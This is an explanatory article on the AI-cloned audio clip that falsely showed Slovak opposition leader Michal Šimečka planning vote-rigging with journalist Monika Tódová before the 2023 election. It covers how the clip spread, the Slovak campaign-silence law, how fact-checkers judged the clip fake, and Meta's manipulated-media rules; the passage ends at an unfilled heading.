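# The fake audio of Michal Šimečka before Slovakia's 2023 election

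## What the clip said, how it spread and who may have made it

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake audio recording spread on social media. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal, pro-EU party Progressive Slovakia (PS), seemed to plan vote-rigging with the investigative journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. The recording was a deepfake, meaning audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. PS lost, and commentators have often called the election the first to be swung by a deepfake.

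### The campaign

Żarna (2026), in *The Russo-Ukrainian War in the Campaign Preceding the Parliamentary Elections*, writes that the election was held early and ended the caretaker government of Ľudovít Ódor, in office since May. The main contest was between PS and Smer, which Dębiec (2023), in *Parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, describes as a national-left party. Smer's leader, Robert Fico, had been prime minister three times and had resigned in 2018 after the murder of Ján Kuciak, a journalist investigating corruption around the government. In 2023 Fico campaigned on ending military aid to Ukraine and opposing sanctions on Russia, while Šimečka wanted Slovakia to stay an active member of the EU and NATO. Smer won with 22.94% of the vote to 17.96% for PS, according to International IDEA's *Slovakia* (2023).

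Tódová writes for the daily Denník N and has reported for years on corruption among people close to Fico. *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*, an article from the International Press Institute (IPI), a press-freedom organisation, cites an analysis that found she was the most attacked journalist in Slovakia in the months before the vote. The attacks often portrayed her as having unexplained money. In *Fake Voices of Europe*, a reconstruction of the case by IPI and the German newspaper taz, she said that people online had claimed she owned a flat too large for her salary, and that Fico had called her the richest journalist in Slovakia.

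Many voters already expected the election to be rigged. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023), the most detailed investigation of the clip's spread, cites a survey by the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO) in which up to 54% of voters feared election fraud. Several parties, above all Smer and the far-right Republika, had campaigned on the subject. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) cites a similar finding from the think tank Globsec that over half the population believed false stories about election manipulation and only 18% trusted the government. One of these false stories was that ESET, a Slovak software company, interfered with the count. *Disinformation Landscape in Slovakia* (Dubóczi and Ružičková, 2023) points out that the Statistical Office counts the votes and uses no ESET software.

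The new element was voice cloning, in which an AI model learns the pitch, timbre and rhythm of a real person's voice from recordings and then produces new speech in that voice. Half a year after the election, OpenAI presented a program that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio, and a party leader and a prominent reporter have far more than that online. Nobody knows exactly how the clip was made. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst at the Czech outlet investigace.cz, told Kőváry Sólymos that someone might have recorded a conversation and dubbed it with AI, or trained a model and generated the audio from it, and that it was impossible to tell which.

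### The recording

The clip is a video that lasts 2 minutes and 13 seconds. Low-resolution photographs of Tódová and Šimečka stay on the screen while two voices talk. The sound is poor, and subtitles show the words.

In IPI's English translation, which is rough in places, the fake Tódová begins by mentioning four polling stations in Bratislava. She adds that the Prešov region is not yet arranged and asks how many votes this will bring. The fake Šimečka says he can't tell, because people in isolated places turn out in large numbers and tend to vote for Fico and "the fascists". He says he has been dealing with people from "the settlements", a common Slovak term for poor Roma communities, and that a *vajda* (a Roma community leader) has told him his people already have practice. He adds that the budget is better than last time. She asks whether somebody will again "pitch the tickets directly",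 which apparently means stuffing the ballot box, and he answers that this is already settled.

She then raises the subject of her reward by asking whether she is going to win a raffle by chance. He replies that the amount, and a form that nobody could prove was a bribe, will depend on the number of seats in parliament. When she worries about being overheard, he says she would get probation at most and that her only real risk is losing her job. Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023) describes the conversation as a phone call, but the dialogue fits a meeting in a public place better. She complains about the people around them, and he breaks off because somebody is calling him.

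The clip combined two accusations that were already circulating, about a stolen election and a bought journalist. The forgery was crude, with unfinished sentences, odd intonation and unnatural pauses. Tódová told Ondřej Kundra, a Czech reporter, that she had dismissed it as ridiculous. ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023) reported that Šimečka called it colossal nonsense. But in Kundra's article, which appeared in English as The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), Tódová recalls friends messaging her that their university-educated colleagues believed the recording and were sharing it.

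Slovaks had by then had a week of cloned voices. The AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Recordings Allegedly Influence Slovakian Election* gives the sequence:

- About a week before the vote, Kulturblog, an outlet with financial and personnel ties to Republika, released audio in which President Zuzana Čaputová seemed to endorse Milan Mazurek, a Republika candidate. The only notice that AI had produced it was a text description on Telegram.
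- Five days before the vote, Republika itself released two videos attacking LGBTQ+ people, with the cloned voices of Čaputová and Šimečka. These carried a disclaimer that the voices were not real.
- On 26 September a false Šimečka announced that PS would raise beer prices by 70 to 100 percent. The database mentions no label on this one. Savoia, in *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*, attributes it to Republika.

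Bloomberg Law's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) reported the day before the vote that the research group Reset had found such voice fakes on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram. Nobody claimed the clip with Tódová, but these earlier fakes are relevant to who made it because they show that people inside Slovak politics were already cloning Šimečka's voice that week, some of them under their own party's name.

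### The route on 28 September

The earliest trace of the clip is a time stamp in the video file, which according to IPI dates from 10:04 that day. Telegram, the messaging app where the clip surfaced, preserves some of the data stored inside video files. The stamp shows when someone saved the video, so the audio could be older.

At 12:05 the clip appeared on the public Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court, a former justice minister under Fico and a supporter of the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Harabin had forwarded it from a hidden private account called "Gabika Ha", the earliest publicly known source. The Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, the Interior Ministry unit that analysed the clip, also identified this account as the first place it appeared on Telegram. Neither the Centre nor the journalists could rule out that it had circulated earlier in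 private chats. Šlerka told Kőváry Sólymos that an analyst can trace a post that comes from a Telegram group, but not one that comes from a hidden personal profile.

Kőváry Sólymos found that Harabin's channel had forwarded the account's posts 27 times since July 2021. On 9 September 2023 these included photographs of Harabin meeting supporters at a festival in Banská Štiavnica, and whoever posted them seems to have accompanied him all day. The account's name resembles that of his wife, Gabriela Harabinová, but nobody has established who ran it. Harabin said he did not remember sharing anything like the clip, and hung up when asked about the account and his wife. His spokesman later told taz that sharing the clip had been a "private decision". Harabin probably knew his source, but this evidence does not show whether that source made the clip or received it from somebody else.

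The clip reached a larger audience three hours later, on Facebook. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament who had visited Russian-occupied Crimea in 2018, posted it on two personal accounts at about 15:00 (15:05 in IPI's timeline). He wrote that he had no doubt it was real, called Šimečka a traitor and a fraudster, and predicted that the police would soon come for Tódová. When Kőváry Sólymos asked where he had found the clip, he said he received about 300 messages and emails and posted what he liked.

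Within another hour the clip was on TikTok and in mailing lists, and it also reached YouTube and Instagram. The chain emails included a written transcript, so recipients could read the accusation without hearing the questionable audio. Denník N and the police published their first warnings the same afternoon, less than two hours after Marček's posts.

### What the reach figures count

Most of the published numbers come from the platforms' counters or from Robert Barca, the fact-checker at the news agency AFP who examined the clip for Meta, Facebook's owner.

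| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Over 13,000 | Views on Harabin's Telegram channel, with almost 500 shares | Kőváry Sólymos |
| About 50,000 | Views through Marček's Facebook posts, with 3,236 reshares | Kőváry Sólymos |
| Over 100,000 | Views on Facebook as a whole, by Barca's count | Kőváry Sólymos, The Dial |
| About 30,000 | Views of one Instagram post, also from Barca | Kőváry Sólymos, The Dial |
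| Over 5,000 | Reshares in total, as the Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats estimated them | Kőváry Sólymos |

These view counts should not be added together, because the Facebook total presumably includes Marček's 50,000, and anyone who saw the clip on both Telegram and Facebook is counted twice. One person can also view a clip several times, though The Dial reports Barca's 100,000 views as 100,000 people. Some views of the posts by Harabin and Marček may date from after the election, when the clip was already famous, because both posts were still online when Kőváry Sólymos published on 8 November. Facebook had about 3.5 million users in Slovakia, so even if each of the 100,000 views came from a different Slovak user, those viewers would be less than 3% of the total.

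Nobody could measure the clip's full spread. Kőváry Sólymos searched CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that covered Facebook pages, public groups and verified profiles, for posts from the last week of September containing "Tódová" or "wiretap". Only 20 of the 47 results concerned the clip. Thirteen reshared it and eight debunked it, with one post apparently doing both. Either the clip had spread almost entirely through ordinary personal accounts, which CrowdTangle did not cover, or pages and groups had deleted their posts after users warned that it was fake. Telegram offered no way to search the contents of videos, and emails leave no public count.

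Daniel Milo, who then headed the Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, told The Dial that his unit had caught "just the tip of the iceberg", because it had no access to closed groups. He may be right, but he was judging material he could not see. De Nadal and Jančárik argue more cautiously that private messaging hides how far false material travels, so a low public count is weak evidence of a small audience. They add that politicians are themselves major spreaders of such material in Slovakia, which fits this clip well, since a former minister and a former member of parliament did most to make it widely known.

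### The case for Russian involvement

On the day the clip appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, published a statement about the Slovak election. According to Reuters' *Slovakia protests at Russian pre-election comment, summons envoy*, the SVR claimed that the United States had instructed its allies to work with local business and political circles to secure a victory for PS. The service's director, Sergei Naryshkin, spoke of blackmail, intimidation and bribery, and the statement named Šimečka. The following evening, the state television channel Rossiya 1 broadcast a report in which Harabin said there were many signs of a rigged election and repeated the story about ESET, this time with the CIA as the company's partner.

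The Slovak Foreign Ministry called the intelligence statement false and summoned the Russian ambassador on 2 October. Russia rejected the accusation. The ministry had also summoned him less than three weeks earlier, when it expelled a Russian diplomat (The Slovak Spectator, *Foreign Ministry summons Russian ambassador over Russia's interference in Slovak election*, 2023).

Milo worked from the hypothesis that Russia was behind the clip. "If I were a Russian operative, that's how I would have done it," he told The Dial. He was more guarded with Denník N, saying that the clip and the Russian statement undoubtedly had similar features but that his unit could not at that point prove a connection. No one has publicly proved one since. IPI nevertheless concludes that the events clearly show how Russia wages its information war, although its own reconstruction does not support so strong a conclusion.

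The similarities are what one would expect even without coordination. Stories about a rigged count had been part of the Slovak campaign for months, and Republika and its allies had shown that cloning Šimečka's voice took no foreign help. Harabin had shared Moscow's positions for years and needed no instructions to pass on a clip or give an interview. The two accusations also differ, since Naryshkin's statement was about American interference and the translated dialogue never mentions the United States. Harabin does not refer to the recording anywhere in the Rossiya 1 transcript that IPI published, and it is uncertain when he gave the interview.

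Much of the suspicion rests on timing, and the published accounts disagree about it. The Dial says the Russian statement came two hours after Harabin's post and that Naryshkin referred to the clip. IPI says the statement came shortly before the clip, and the reported clock times support that order. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, carried the statement at 11:43. IPI identifies this as Moscow time, while Kőváry Sólymos calls it local time without naming a place. Moscow is one hour ahead of Bratislava in late September, so 11:43 in Moscow was 10:43 in Slovakia, 82 minutes before Harabin's post. (The timeline in *Fake Voices of Europe* gives 9:43, which subtracts an hour too many, but its main text gives 10:43.) Even if 11:43 was Bratislava time, the statement came 22 minutes before the post. The Dial gives no clock time for the statement, and neither Reuters nor Kőváry Sólymos mentions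 any reference in it to a recording.

It is less clear whether the statement also came before the video file, because neither account of the time stamp gives its time zone. If 10:04 was Bratislava time, the file existed 39 minutes before RIA's report, and its maker either knew what was coming or happened to be working on the same theme. But video files often store time stamps in Universal Time. If this one did, 10:04 would be 12:04 in Bratislava, one minute before Harabin posted, and somebody could have read the Russian news first and then saved or released the clip to go with it. The surviving times fit a Russian operation, a Slovak opportunist and coincidence about equally well.

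### The criminal complaint

With help from Safe.Journalism.SK, a platform for protecting journalists, Tódová filed a criminal complaint with the police for suspected defamation and damage to the rights of others, IPI reported. In January 2024 the prosecutor's office refused to open an investigation because, according to Tódová, it saw no recognisable criminal offence.

Two months later, in March 2024, Women Press Freedom reported that the prosecutor was investigating after all and that Tódová had testified on 6 March. It did not explain the reversal. As of late 2026, no charge, named suspect or decision to close the case appears to have become public, although a decision could have been made with little press coverage.

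## How fact-checkers and authorities answered during the campaign silence

The clip appeared about twelve hours into the moratorium, the ban on campaigning before a Slovak election, and many accounts treat this timing as the main reason it was dangerous. Kundra made the strongest claim, writing in The Dial that neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the clip, and that officials could say only that it concerned the chairman of one of the parties. WIRED's *Slovakia's Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023) more cautiously called the post "difficult to widely debunk" under the election rules, and Schneier repeated the passage on a security blog in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, by De Nadal and Jančárik, describes the silence as a ban on media discussion of election-related developments.

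But Šimečka, Denník N and AFP all publicly called the clip fake during the silence. They could do this because the law is narrower than most of these descriptions suggest, although it did restrict television, radio and print.

### What the law bans

The moratorium comes from the Národná rada's *Zákon o volebnej kampani* (2014), the Slovak parliament's Act on the Election Campaign. The version in force in spring 2022 defines a campaign as activity, usually paid, by parties, coalitions and candidates that promotes or attacks a contestant, and requires it to stop 48 hours before election day. ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, also gave the period as 48 hours in its report before the 2023 vote.

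Election day was Saturday 30 September, so the campaign silence began at midnight between Wednesday and Thursday, as Bednárik told Slovak public radio's audience on Wednesday in *Moratorium begins today at midnight*. IPI gives the start as Thursday morning, which is more than ten hours too late. The silence ended at 22:45 on Saturday, because it lasts nationwide until the last polling station closes, and one in Považská Bystrica had to stay open longer after voting there stopped for 45 minutes. It lasted almost 71 hours.

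A separate provision bars radio, television, on-demand video services, newspapers, other publications and news agencies from publishing information in favour of or against a contestant during the 48 hours and on election day until voting ends. The Act exempts "broadcasting via the internet" from this rule. It also forbids anyone from publishing opinion polls in the same period.

| Who | What the Act bans during the silence | Fine |
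|---|---|---|
| A party | Campaigning, including by its candidates | €30,000 to €300,000 |
| A company or self-employed person | Campaigning | €3,000 to €100,000 |
| A publisher or news agency | Information for or against a contestant | €1,000 to €10,000 |
| Any individual | Promoting or attacking a party in a public place, for example by speaking, putting up posters or handing out gifts | €300 to €30,000 |

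Complaints about television go to the Council for Media Services, the same regulator that reported the clip to the platforms.

The Act's condition about payment mattered most to anyone who wanted to answer the clip. On election day the State Election Commission considered complaints about videos and social media posts that had appeared during the silence. It ruled in *Uznesenia zo 42. zasadnutia Štátnej komisie* (2023) that neither a free post nor a video that people do not usually pay for breaks the moratorium. The Commission cited its own rulings from March 2016, so this interpretation was not new. At the same meeting it fined a candidate in the 2022 regional elections €1,500 because a sponsored Facebook post was still running two days before that vote. Bednárik's report had also mentioned the exemption for unpaid posts, so parties could have known about it before the clip appeared.

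The exemption also covered the clip. Harabin and Marček shared it on their own accounts, and under the Commission's interpretation, a free post of this kind did not breach the moratorium, though it may have broken other laws. The silence was therefore strictest in broadcasting and print, while the clip was spreading through social media and email.

### Where caution went further than the law

Šimečka took no legal risk by posting a denial on X. The legal position of Denník N and AFP was less clear, because the Act names both periodical publications and news agencies, and it is not obvious that a written article on a website counts as internet broadcasting. An article that exposes a forgery also helps the politician whose voice was forged, so a strict official could call it information in a party's favour, while a more lenient one could call it information about a recording. Both organisations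 published anyway, and the accounts of the case mention no fine for either.

Broadcasters faced the same uncertainty and had no exemption for their ordinary programmes. If they avoided the subject, the silence probably did the most harm there. Someone who received the clip in a chain email and followed neither Šimečka nor Denník N online might have learned that it was fake only from the television or radio news.

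Kundra's claim about the government is harder to support. The rule on information for and against contestants lists types of media, which do not include police forces or ministries. A police post on Facebook costs nothing, so naming the clip there would apparently have been as lawful as Šimečka's denial. The police may have read the Act more strictly or worried about other duties of neutrality. They also had a practical reason for caution, since a statement clearing an opposition leader of vote-rigging two days before the election could itself have looked like interference. But the Interior Ministry commented on the clip in Denník N that same night, which it could not have done if the law had silenced the government.

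### The answers by the clock

According to IPI's timeline, Tódová received a link to the clip from a Facebook user at about 15:20 on Thursday, 15 minutes after Marček posted it. The newsroom contacted the police. Tódová told The Dial that a fan sent her the clip the day before the election, but her newspaper had already issued a denial by that day, a Friday.

AFP began checking the clip at 15:45. Barca told Kőváry Sólymos that people in "the expert community" had pointed out Marček's posts, and that Meta had not alerted AFP. At 15:58 Denník N posted a short statement that the video was a hoax, 53 minutes after the clip reached Marček's Facebook followers and almost four hours after Harabin put it on Telegram. Its editor-in-chief, Matúš Kostolný, wrote that the deepfake used Tódová's voice to speak made-up sentences. WIRED reported that Šimečka also denied the conversation immediately, though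 the published accounts give no exact time. ANSA reported that he accused his opponents of making "another fake video", which suggests he connected it with the earlier fakes of his voice.

The police posted their warning on Facebook at 16:41. (Kőváry Sólymos puts this an hour after Marček's post, but by IPI's times it was 96 minutes.) They wrote that they had intercepted several manipulative election-related videos and audio recordings, and urged the public to beware of AI-generated fakes and not to let interest groups exploit them through lies. The post did not name Šimečka or Tódová or describe the conversation. Someone who had just heard the clip might have guessed what the police meant, but the warning gave no reason to distrust this recording more than any other.

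The Council for Media Services took the matter to the platforms rather than the public. The Dial reported that Council staff examined the clip, consulted Milo at the Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, and then told Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok that it was a clear manipulation and asked them to block it or label it as fake. The article places this "roughly three hours later" but does not make the starting point clear. If the starting point was Harabin's post, the Council contacted the platforms at about 15:00, just as the clip was reaching Facebook. The Centre later described the platforms' response as slow and inadequate, according to Agence Europe's *Slovakian Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats regrets ineffectiveness of measures*.

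AFP published its full analysis at 21:51, about six hours after starting. It also rated the posts false in Meta's system and attached a link to the article. At 22:47 Denník N followed with a longer piece that included the Interior Ministry's statement. ANSA reports, without giving a time, that Demagog, another fact-checking organisation that worked with Meta, confirmed AFP's conclusion. On Friday afternoon Bloomberg Law named Šimečka and described the supposed conversation about buying Roma votes, so readers of the foreign press in English could find the details during the silence.

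AFP's Slovak office also complained to the State Election Commission about false videos online. The Commission answered on Saturday, while people were voting. It said it knew of no manipulation in any polling district in Slovakia and passed the rest of the complaint to law enforcement. Its resolution does not identify the videos, but it did officially answer the accusation of rigging. The answer came too late for most voters to hear about it before they voted.

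Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation attacks for PS, told IPI, "The damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days." The reaction to this clip was faster. A Facebook user who looked for a denial could find one within an hour of Marček's post, and a detailed analysis before midnight. It is unclear how many people did, because the published accounts give view counts for the clip but not for the denials.

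### How they judged the clip to be fake

Both people in the supposed conversation denied that it took place. Their denials were some evidence that the recording was fake, but people caught in a genuine recording would probably deny it too, so the fact-checkers needed evidence from the audio itself.

Barca listed the times in the clip where the intonation and melody of the speech were unnatural. He also consulted specialists in technology, social platforms and hybrid threats. AFP concluded that the recording contained several anomalies and that the voices were not natural, but acknowledged that no tool could identify AI-made content with absolute certainty. Milo's unit also based its conclusion on how the two speakers talked, including their unnatural tempo, unfinished sentences and odd pauses.

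Some of these signs are weak evidence on their own. People hesitate and break off sentences in real conversations, and a hidden microphone in a noisy place would also record bad sound. The wrong melody is better evidence, since native speakers seldom get the rhythm of their own language wrong for long, but it is still a judgement by ear.

AFP, Demagog, the Centre, the Council and Šlerka all considered the clip inauthentic. Their conclusions were not fully independent, because the Council had consulted Milo, and AFP and the Centre listened for much the same faults. There is still little reason to doubt that the clip was fake, because the published accounts cite no expert who thought it genuine, and nobody appears to have come forward with a longer recording or a witness to the meeting.

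### Why no detector settled the question

Barca told Kőváry Sólymos that he knew of no "affordable and reliable methods" for detecting AI-generated audio. Michael Colborne, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, said much the same about audio, video and photographs, and stressed that a tool had to be accessible as well as effective. Both were describing what a newsroom could use in 2023, and a specialist laboratory with more time might have been able to do more.

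An audio detector is usually an AI model trained on many examples of real and synthetic speech. It scores a new recording based on small differences between the two. Noise and repeated compression can hide those differences or create misleading ones. A detector may also be less accurate with a language or voice-cloning program that was rare in its training examples. The clip would have been difficult to test because two people speak Slovak over poor sound, and most copies had already passed through at least one app.

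Colborne said that unreliable tools for checking images had led people to wrong conclusions, partly because users did not understand the tools' limits. He was equally worried about people dismissing real material as AI without proof. De Nadal and Jančárik use the existing term "liar's dividend" for this, meaning that liars benefit when the public no longer trusts anything. They also describe the opposite danger, that politicians will present a deepfake as genuine and claim to believe it. If Marček doubted the clip he had vouched for, nobody could easily have shown it.

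Another weakness of the police warning is that a general message that fake recordings are circulating may make people more suspicious of all recordings, including genuine ones. Barca's list of faults instead gave people something to check in this recording.

### What has changed in Slovakia

The 48-hour rule was still in use in 2025. In a case before the Najvyšší správny súd SR, the Supreme Administrative Court, a woman challenged the result of a mayoral election in the village of Štefanovce, which the winner had won with 25 votes. She argued that the winner had campaigned during the silence, citing the same paragraph of the Act that ended the campaign in 2023. Her argument is not evidence of whether parliament has changed other parts of the law, such as the rules for the media.

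In late 2023, Kundra saw reason to fear that Fico would shut down the Council for Media Services and the Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, which were then about a year and a half old. Fico declined to comment. Milo no longer headed the Centre by the time IPI published its reconstruction of the case. The Council, however, has gained powers. Parliament passed the changes in June 2024 to bring Slovak law into line with the EU's Digital Services Act, and some of them took effect on 28 June 2025 (Richter, 2025, *Amendments to Statute on Media Services enter into force*).

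The Council now oversees online platforms, search engines and other internet intermediaries as well as audiovisual media. It can carry out inspections and order interim measures, and fines for breaking the statute can reach 6% of a company's global annual turnover. It can also appoint "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must prioritise. In a similar case, a fact-checking group with that status might get a faster answer, but only if the recording was illegal and not merely false. Illegality could be difficult to establish in the two days before a vote, since the prosecutor in Tódová's case at first found no recognisable crime.

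In November 2026, Slovjaková reported in *Hoax o hajlujúcom Šimečkovi šíril aj český poslanec. Líder PS reaguje* that Libor Vondráček, a Czech member of parliament, had shared a doctored photograph in which Šimečka seemed to give a Nazi salute at a protest in Bratislava. Vondráček corrected the post and apologised after PS objected. By contrast, Marček's copies of the audio clip were still on Facebook almost six weeks after AFP had rated them false.

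## Meta's rules on fake audio and what the platforms did

Marček's posts could stay on Facebook because Meta's rules did not require their removal. In September 2023, Meta's manipulated-media policy provided for removing some deepfakes, but only videos. Its third-party fact-checking programme, in which AFP rated the clip, also covered audio, but Meta added a warning to posts rated false and ranked them lower in users' feeds rather than deleting them.

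### The removal rule

The policy page that Meta published dates from November 2020. Its core wording had not changed by February 2024, as the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) shows. (The Board, which Meta funds but which is separate from the company, reviews its content decisions.) Meta banned a video if it met three conditions:

- Somebody had edited or synthesised it in a way that an average person would not notice.
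- It would probably convince an average person that its subject had said words they never said.
- AI had produced it by combining, replacing or superimposing content so that the result looked like an authentic video.

Parody and satire were exempt. The page's introduction mentions images, audio and video, but the ban names only videos. Meta told the Oversight Board that when it introduced the rule, it considered videos of people speaking the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this was still a good reason for limiting the ban to videos. It said that audio can contain fewer signs of forgery than video, and so may mislead people more.

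The clip was an awkward case because it was technically a video. Its maker had arguably superimposed synthetic speech onto a video, which is close to the wording of the third condition.

But only the voices were synthetic, and nobody would have mistaken two still photographs for footage of the conversation. Meta told the Oversight Board that the signs of editing it looked for were unnatural facial movements, odd pixelation when a head turned and lips out of sync with the sound, none of which can occur in a photograph. Meta does not appear to have published a ruling on the clip, but it later called a very similar recording from Iraqi Kurdistan, also played over pictures of two politicians, an "audio clip". The more natural reading is that the Slovak clip counted as audio and fell outside the ban.

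Meta's handling of Republika's earlier voice fakes casts some doubt on this. According to the AI Incident Database, Meta reviewed the party's two videos with cloned voices and left them up because they carried a disclaimer and came across as satire. Meta would not have needed either reason if it had considered all cloned voices outside the policy. But the database does not record which rule Meta applied, so this is only a hint that the policy's limits were less clear within the company than in the written rules.

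Richard Kuchta, an analyst at Reset, said in WIRED's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the disclaimer appeared only 15 seconds into a 20-second video. Anyone who stopped watching earlier heard a politician's voice without any warning. YouTube was stricter with at least some of the party's fakes. It eventually removed two posts that imitated Šimečka, including the one about beer prices, according to a Euractiv report that the database quotes.

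Even if the clip had counted as a video, an ordinary user's complaint might not have led to its removal. Meta noted on its page that it needed "additional information and/or context to enforce" the rule. The Oversight Board had learned in other cases that this phrase meant only specialised teams applied a rule, not the reviewers who handle most reports. The Board asked Meta to clarify whether that was true here.

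Meta's other rules offered no easier way to remove the clip. The ban on voter interference covered false information about the voting process, but not about candidates. The rules on bullying and harassment exempted criminal allegations against adults, and the clip was entirely about the supposed crime of buying votes.

### What a false rating did

Fact-checkers could rate a post as false, altered, partly false or missing context. The "altered" rating explicitly covered audio, whether or not AI had produced it. When fact-checkers rated a post false or altered, Meta hid it behind a warning screen that users had to click through, linked to the fact-checkers' article and ranked the post lower in people's feeds. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for demoting posts without telling the people who wrote them or letting them appeal.

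Kőváry Sólymos found that Facebook flagged Marček's video the same day. AFP had published its analysis at 21:51, so his followers could watch the clip for almost seven hours before the warning appeared. No published figure shows how many of the views on his posts came before the warning, so it is impossible to say how much the warning helped.

The warning may also not have appeared on every copy of the clip. When fact-checkers rated a video on its own, Meta's software looked for identical and nearly identical copies and labelled them all. But when they rated a whole post, Meta labelled only posts that combined the same video with the same caption. For this reason, Meta had not labelled the altered video of Biden that the Board reviewed, although fact-checkers had already rated other posts containing it. It is unclear from the published accounts which kind of rating AFP gave. If it rated Marček's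 posts as a whole, somebody could have avoided the warning by uploading the clip with a new caption.

Meta also exempted politicians' statements from fact-checking. The exemption did not cover Marček, a former member of parliament, but it might have covered a sitting politician who repeated the accusation in their own words.

### Blocked, deleted or left online

Published accounts disagree about whether Meta blocked the clip that evening or never removed it. Women Press Freedom reported that Meta did not answer a request to take it down. Kőváry Sólymos writes that Facebook, YouTube and TikTok "blocked or deleted" the problematic content after the Council for Media Services alerted them, but also that Marček's copy was still on Facebook on 8 November.

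"Blocked" most likely refers to the warning screen. Anyone who opened a flagged post saw a notice instead of the recording and had to click again to play it, which could reasonably be called a block. Facebook may also have deleted some copies, but it left up the most widely shared one that AFP had found.

TikTok and YouTube probably removed copies. The article does not separate their actions from Facebook's or give times, so it is unclear which company acted first. Telegram, where Harabin first made the clip public, took no visible action, and the recording was still available there in November. The other three companies could not remove the copies on Telegram or in chain emails.

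### Complaints about too little moderation and too much

The EU's Digital Services Act had applied to the largest platforms for about a month when the clip appeared. It requires them to assess and reduce risks to elections, and Article 35 lists prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video as one measure they can take. Meta's removal rule therefore covered fewer kinds of fakes than EU legislators had in mind. The Act does not require platforms to delete a recording merely because it is false. Kuchta said the law had put pressure on platforms to expand their moderation and fact-checking, and that Meta had hired more fact-checkers for the Slovak election.

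The Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats found the platforms' response slow and inadequate. It singled out Meta in a report of 17 October 2023, which Agence Europe summarised. The Centre gave the example of a video that users or officials had flagged to Meta 48 times, and said Meta had dealt with barely more than half of these complaints.

Agence Europe does not identify the video. It may have been the clip with Tódová, which spread in many copies through personal accounts, and somebody might have reported each copy separately. It could also have been any of the other false videos in the campaign. "Dealt with" is also vague, since Meta could have reviewed a report and left the video up. If the 48 reports concerned identical copies, though, the example would show a specific fault, because software that could recognise a copy should not have needed a separate report for each one. By then, the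 European Commission, the EU's executive, had sent Meta and other companies formal requests for information to check whether they were complying with the DSA.

Republican staff on the US House Judiciary Committee made the opposite complaint in February 2026. In *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*, they accuse the European Commission of pressing platforms to censor lawful political speech, and present the Slovak election as the first national vote affected after the DSA became enforceable. They obtained internal company documents by subpoena.

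The documents show that the Commission asked several platforms on 5 September 2023 what measures they planned for the election, and questioned TikTok separately a week later. On 26 September TikTok had a spreadsheet of at least 63 "problematic accounts", each with 1,000 to 120,000 followers. It banned 19 of them, five for spreading hate, and found few or no violations in 16 others, some of them satirical. The staff also quote TikTok's moderation guidelines for the election, in which TikTok classed "There are only two genders" as hate speech while acknowledging that such claims were common in Slovak politics.

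The spreadsheet is the better evidence. Its compilers listed one aggressive political account even though they thought it "most probably complies" with TikTok's rules, and described another as mostly unproblematic entertainment. It is fair to ask why officials sent a platform such a list four days before a vote. But the staff infer a request for bans from the description of the accounts as problematic, and TikTok left most of them online. The evidence on gender is weaker. The Commission asked TikTok to explain its risk assessment and how it enforced its rules, and the staff quote no request from the Commission about gender in their account of Slovakia.

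The staff's account of the Slovak election deals with TikTok and never mentions the recording, Šimečka or deepfakes, and the list of accounts went out two days before the clip appeared. Neither can therefore show that anyone censored the clip, or that Meta was right to leave it up. *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* (Nuttall, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the allegations "pure nonsense" and "completely unfounded". His denial did not address the individual documents.

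A similar dispute had started in Slovakia in November 2025, when the interior minister, Matúš Šutaj Eštok, said that the governments of 2022 and 2023 had asked Facebook and other platforms to delete posts and accounts that were inconvenient for them. TASR's *Sutaj Estok* reports that he named both the Council and the Centre, proposed an audit of the Council and wanted to consider replacing the Centre with specialised units. He was relying on an article on the website marker.sk about posts critical of the government or of liberal views. TASR does not mention the clip, but the two institutions he accused had examined it and reported it to the platforms.

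### From removal to labels

Meta's policy changed after a case unrelated to Slovakia. A seven-second Facebook video looped real footage of President Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's clothes, so that he seemed to touch her chest repeatedly. Meta left it up because it wasn't made with AI and didn't show Biden saying anything he hadn't said. On 5 February 2024 the Oversight Board upheld that decision under the existing rules but called the rules "incoherent". It recommended that Meta extend them to audio and to content showing people doing things they hadn't done, and apply the same rules whether or not AI was used. It also asked Meta to label manipulated media instead of removing it, unless the content broke another rule.

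The Board preferred labels partly because deletion can fuel accusations of bias and a cover-up. This would have been a serious risk in Slovakia, where many voters already expected fraud and the recording was supposedly evidence of it. Some Board members disagreed and thought a false video that people might take as evidence of a serious crime harmed the election and should be removed, because milder measures would not prevent the damage. Their description fits the Slovak clip better than the looped footage of Biden, which was obviously edited.

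In April 2024, Meta agreed in *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* that its approach had been too narrow. The Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy* welcomed the company's promise to carry out all three recommendations. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company began labelling a wider range of video, audio and images in May 2024. The reform extended the policy to audio but replaced removal with labelling, so Meta would still leave a recording like the Slovak one online.

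### A similar recording in Iraqi Kurdistan

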